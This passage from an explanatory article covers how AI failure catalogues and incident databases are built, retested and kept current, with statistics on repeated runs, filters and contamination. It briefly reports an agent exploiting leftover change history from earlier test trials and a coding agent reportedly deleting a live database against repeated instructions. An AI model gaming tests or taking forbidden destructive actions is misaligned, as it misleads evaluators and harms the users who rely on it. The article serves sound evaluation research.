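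| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of ten models on the first column alone, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. The result for people somewhat overstates how well they do, because the same people's answers determined which pairs entered the test.

Apparent fixes also need to be tested on both kinds of prompt, those with a hidden requirement and those without. On an earlier, looser set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering. The share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was supposed to help with, so the whole gain came from the other prompts.

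Anthropic had a similar problem with web search and needed both questions that should trigger a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that shouldn't, such as who founded Apple. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for improving small models. For every 100 failures, the system adds 30 to 100 cases the model already gets right.

### Why one retest proves little

If a model fails on 20% of runs, a single retest will show no failure 80% of the time. Ten retests will show none 11% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. The general formula is

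P(no failure in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the failure rate and the runs are independent.

A failure catalogue can look out of date even when the model has not changed, because the same prompt can fail on one try and pass on the next. Suppose someone tries 1,000 prompts once each, and the model has a 20% chance of failing on each one. About 200 prompts will fail and enter the catalogue. If those 200 are retested on the same model, about 160 will pass, so about 80% of the failures will appear fixed.

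Developers can compare repeated runs of the old and new versions. If the old version fails 4 times in 20 and the new one never fails in 20, the update has probably helped, but the evidence is not strong. If the update had made no difference, all four failures would fall among the old version's runs about 5% of the time. With 10 failures in 50 runs before the update and none in 50 after, that chance is below 0.1%.

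Large sets of regression tests can produce failures by chance. If a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 200 tests, there is an 87% chance that it fails at least one. A single new failure is therefore a reason to rerun that test before concluding that the update broke something.

The runs also have to be independent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left over from earlier trials. Anthropic recommends starting each trial in a clean environment.

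### Why a recorded failure may vanish

Even a failure that occurs every time can disappear without any change to the model. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six prompt conditions, 20 times each. With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. Adding details about the user's car and location raised the score to 30%. A prompt that made the model set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%, and all the additions together to 100%.

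Jo had noticed the problem because an interview product answered "drive" while other systems answered "walk". According to a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the product's instructions have since grown to more than 60 lines. The follow-up did not test the version that gave the original answer. Retesting the product with its current instructions may therefore do little to explain why it once succeeded.

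A product can also add a filter that blocks the bad answer before the user sees it. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filters work on past failures. They reviewed over 700 incidents, mostly from public reports, and found 68 conversations with enough evidence and detail to replay. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation that a filter should let through.

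| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o as a moderator | 61 | 5 |

Most of the filters would have missed many of these failures. GPT-4o did much better, but it had drafted the corrected replies, which may have made it less likely to flag those replies. Le Jeune and colleagues work at Giskard, which sells tests for AI systems. They caution against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

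A failure can also disappear when someone corrects the marking. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the marking program rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, its score rose to 95%.

Finally, the published example may have ended up in the model's training data. The model then answers that question correctly but may still make the same mistake on other questions.

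### What fresh variants can reveal

Variants that nobody has published help to distinguish these explanations, especially if developers can also run the new model with the old instructions and without a filter:

| Explanation | Original question | Fresh variants | New model with old instructions, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Passes | Mostly pass | Passes original and most variants |
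| Training on the example | Passes | Mostly fail | Passes original, fails most variants |
| Product filter | No longer gives the bad answer | Depends on how much the filter covers | Fails |
| Changed instructions | Passes | Often pass | Fails |
| Luck | Passes once | Mixed results | Fails at the old rate when repeated |

Testers also need to run the old model on the variants, because they may be easier or harder than the original question. Suppose the old version answers the original question correctly 10% of the time and the new one 100%. If the score on 50 fresh variants rises only from 20% to 24%, the developer probably fixed only the original question. If the old version already answered 90% of the variants correctly, the variants don't share the cause of the original failure and can't show whether the developer fixed it.

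Ribeiro and colleagues' results show that high accuracy on familiar examples can be misleading. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with a negation in a standard set of film reviews, but it failed on 84.8% of CheckList's new sentences with a negation at the end. The new sentences were about airlines instead of films, which may explain part of the difference.

Rewording a bug report sometimes makes little difference to how well models perform on it. *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models could write a software test that reproduces a reported bug. StarCoder succeeded on 24.1% of the original reports and 21.1% of reworded ones, while a GPT model succeeded on 36.5% and 35.5%. This suggests the models didn't depend much on the exact wording. But the bugs were the same, so a model that had seen a bug's solution might still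 have recognised it.

The car-wash failure carried over to new situations. The six open models that failed got none of 36 car-wash prompts right, and only 9 of 72 prompts about a petrol station or a tyre shop. In July 2026, five months after the question went viral, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving 46% of the time.

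Li and colleagues warn that training on the viral question may have raised some scores. Their paired questions partly correct for this, because a model that has only learned to say "drive" loses points when walking is the right answer.

### The share of old failures that remain

A model that still fails on 30 of a catalogue's 200 entries does not necessarily fail on 15% of requests, because the entries may describe situations that come up once in 10,000 uses or several times a day. Anthropic notes that users' reports are also skewed towards severe problems.

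A catalogue also leaves out failures that a new version introduces. Suppose an update fixes 170 of 200 recorded failures but creates 150 unrecorded ones. Only 15% of the recorded failures remain, but the model now has 180 failures in total, nearly as many as before.

Removing old entries also changes the share of entries that the model fails. If a catalogue has 200 entries and the model fails 30, the share is 15%. If the editors then drop 100 entries that the model passes, the share rises to 30%.

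*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much such percentages depend on the sources. The registry collects 487 public records about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI took the action, and 24% of these involved actual harm rather than a demonstration. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises that figure to 40%. Kumar and colleagues say neither figure estimates the risk of using an agent.

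### Who reuses incident records

The AI Incident Database was designed for product managers, risk officers and engineers, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The database follows the example of aviation, where incident reports have helped make flying safer. Much of its documented use is in research and education, though companies may use it without publishing anything about it.

- For risk assessment, *LITMUS* (2026) describes a tool that predicts which risks apply to a planned AI system. Its developers had a language model rewrite real incidents as plans for systems that hadn't yet caused harm, then checked whether the tool identified the risk. Incident databases don't record which risks are irrelevant, so the developers had ChatGPT write 120 examples of those.
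- Researchers use incidents to classify harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites one classification of privacy risks built from 321 incidents and another of AI failures built from 283.
- *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) lists studies of the database's role in regulation and teaching, and risk assessments in healthcare, cybersecurity and hiring that draw on it.

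Incident records can also show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, a kind InjecAgent doesn't include, and 87 of them caused actual harm. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The comparison doesn't show how much this gap matters, and the researchers' employer sells security products for agents.

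The AI Incident Database's main goal is to prevent repeated failures, but these uses don't show that a catalogue does so. A class may learn about an incident without any developer changing a product. Anthropic says that turning failures into tests keeps the failures from returning, but it bases this on experience, not on a comparison between teams with and without such tests.

Counting repeated incidents, such as invented court citations, wouldn't settle the question either, because the count also depends on how many people use AI. A better study would give some developers a set of old failures to use as regression tests, then compare their later products with other developers' products on new variants of those failures.

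### Keeping a catalogue current

A test result is hard to interpret if the catalogue has since changed. Kumar and colleagues give each record a permanent identifier that they never reuse, and their published figures refer to a fixed copy of the registry. Li and colleagues calculated a digital fingerprint of each batch of questions before running any model on it. If anyone edits a question, the fingerprint changes, so others can check that the researchers didn't adjust the test after seeing the results.

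Editors can mark an entry as retired, with the date, the model version and the number of runs without the failure, instead of deleting it, because the failure may return or still affect a cheaper model that few people have tested. Anthropic moves tasks that a model passes reliably into a separate regression set, where it expects a score close to 100%.

Duplicates give one weakness too much weight. If ten of 50 entries are versions of the car-wash question, one fix can remove a fifth of the recorded failures. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating two incidents as the same kind of failure if one safeguard more specific than "be more careful" would catch both.

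Duplicates matter less to someone who only needs a minimum estimate of how many incidents have occurred. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harm is so underreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

Licences can limit reuse, because a catalogue's owner can usually share its own labels freely but not a newspaper article or someone else's conversation. Kumar and colleagues publish only short quotations from their sources, and plan to state separate terms for the quotations and for their own labels and code.

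Catalogues also need money and staff after launch. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, sponsored the AI Incident Database. By early 2025, a world map of AI incidents had not been updated since 2021 and its data were no longer accessible, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Users can protect themselves by keeping copies, and seven of the nine incident databases compared in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) let people export the data directly.

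Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the testing system while product teams and subject experts write most of the tests.

Editors also have to decide which cases to publish. A public case lets other developers check their own models, but it can end up in training data. Gensyn expects an evidence market to produce a reusable test, which would have the same problem. For security flaws, publishing the full input may also help attackers, so Kumar and colleagues leave out new working exploits.

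A reasonable compromise is to publish the original failure and a few variants and keep the other variants private. Even the private variants need replacing eventually, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to that developer.
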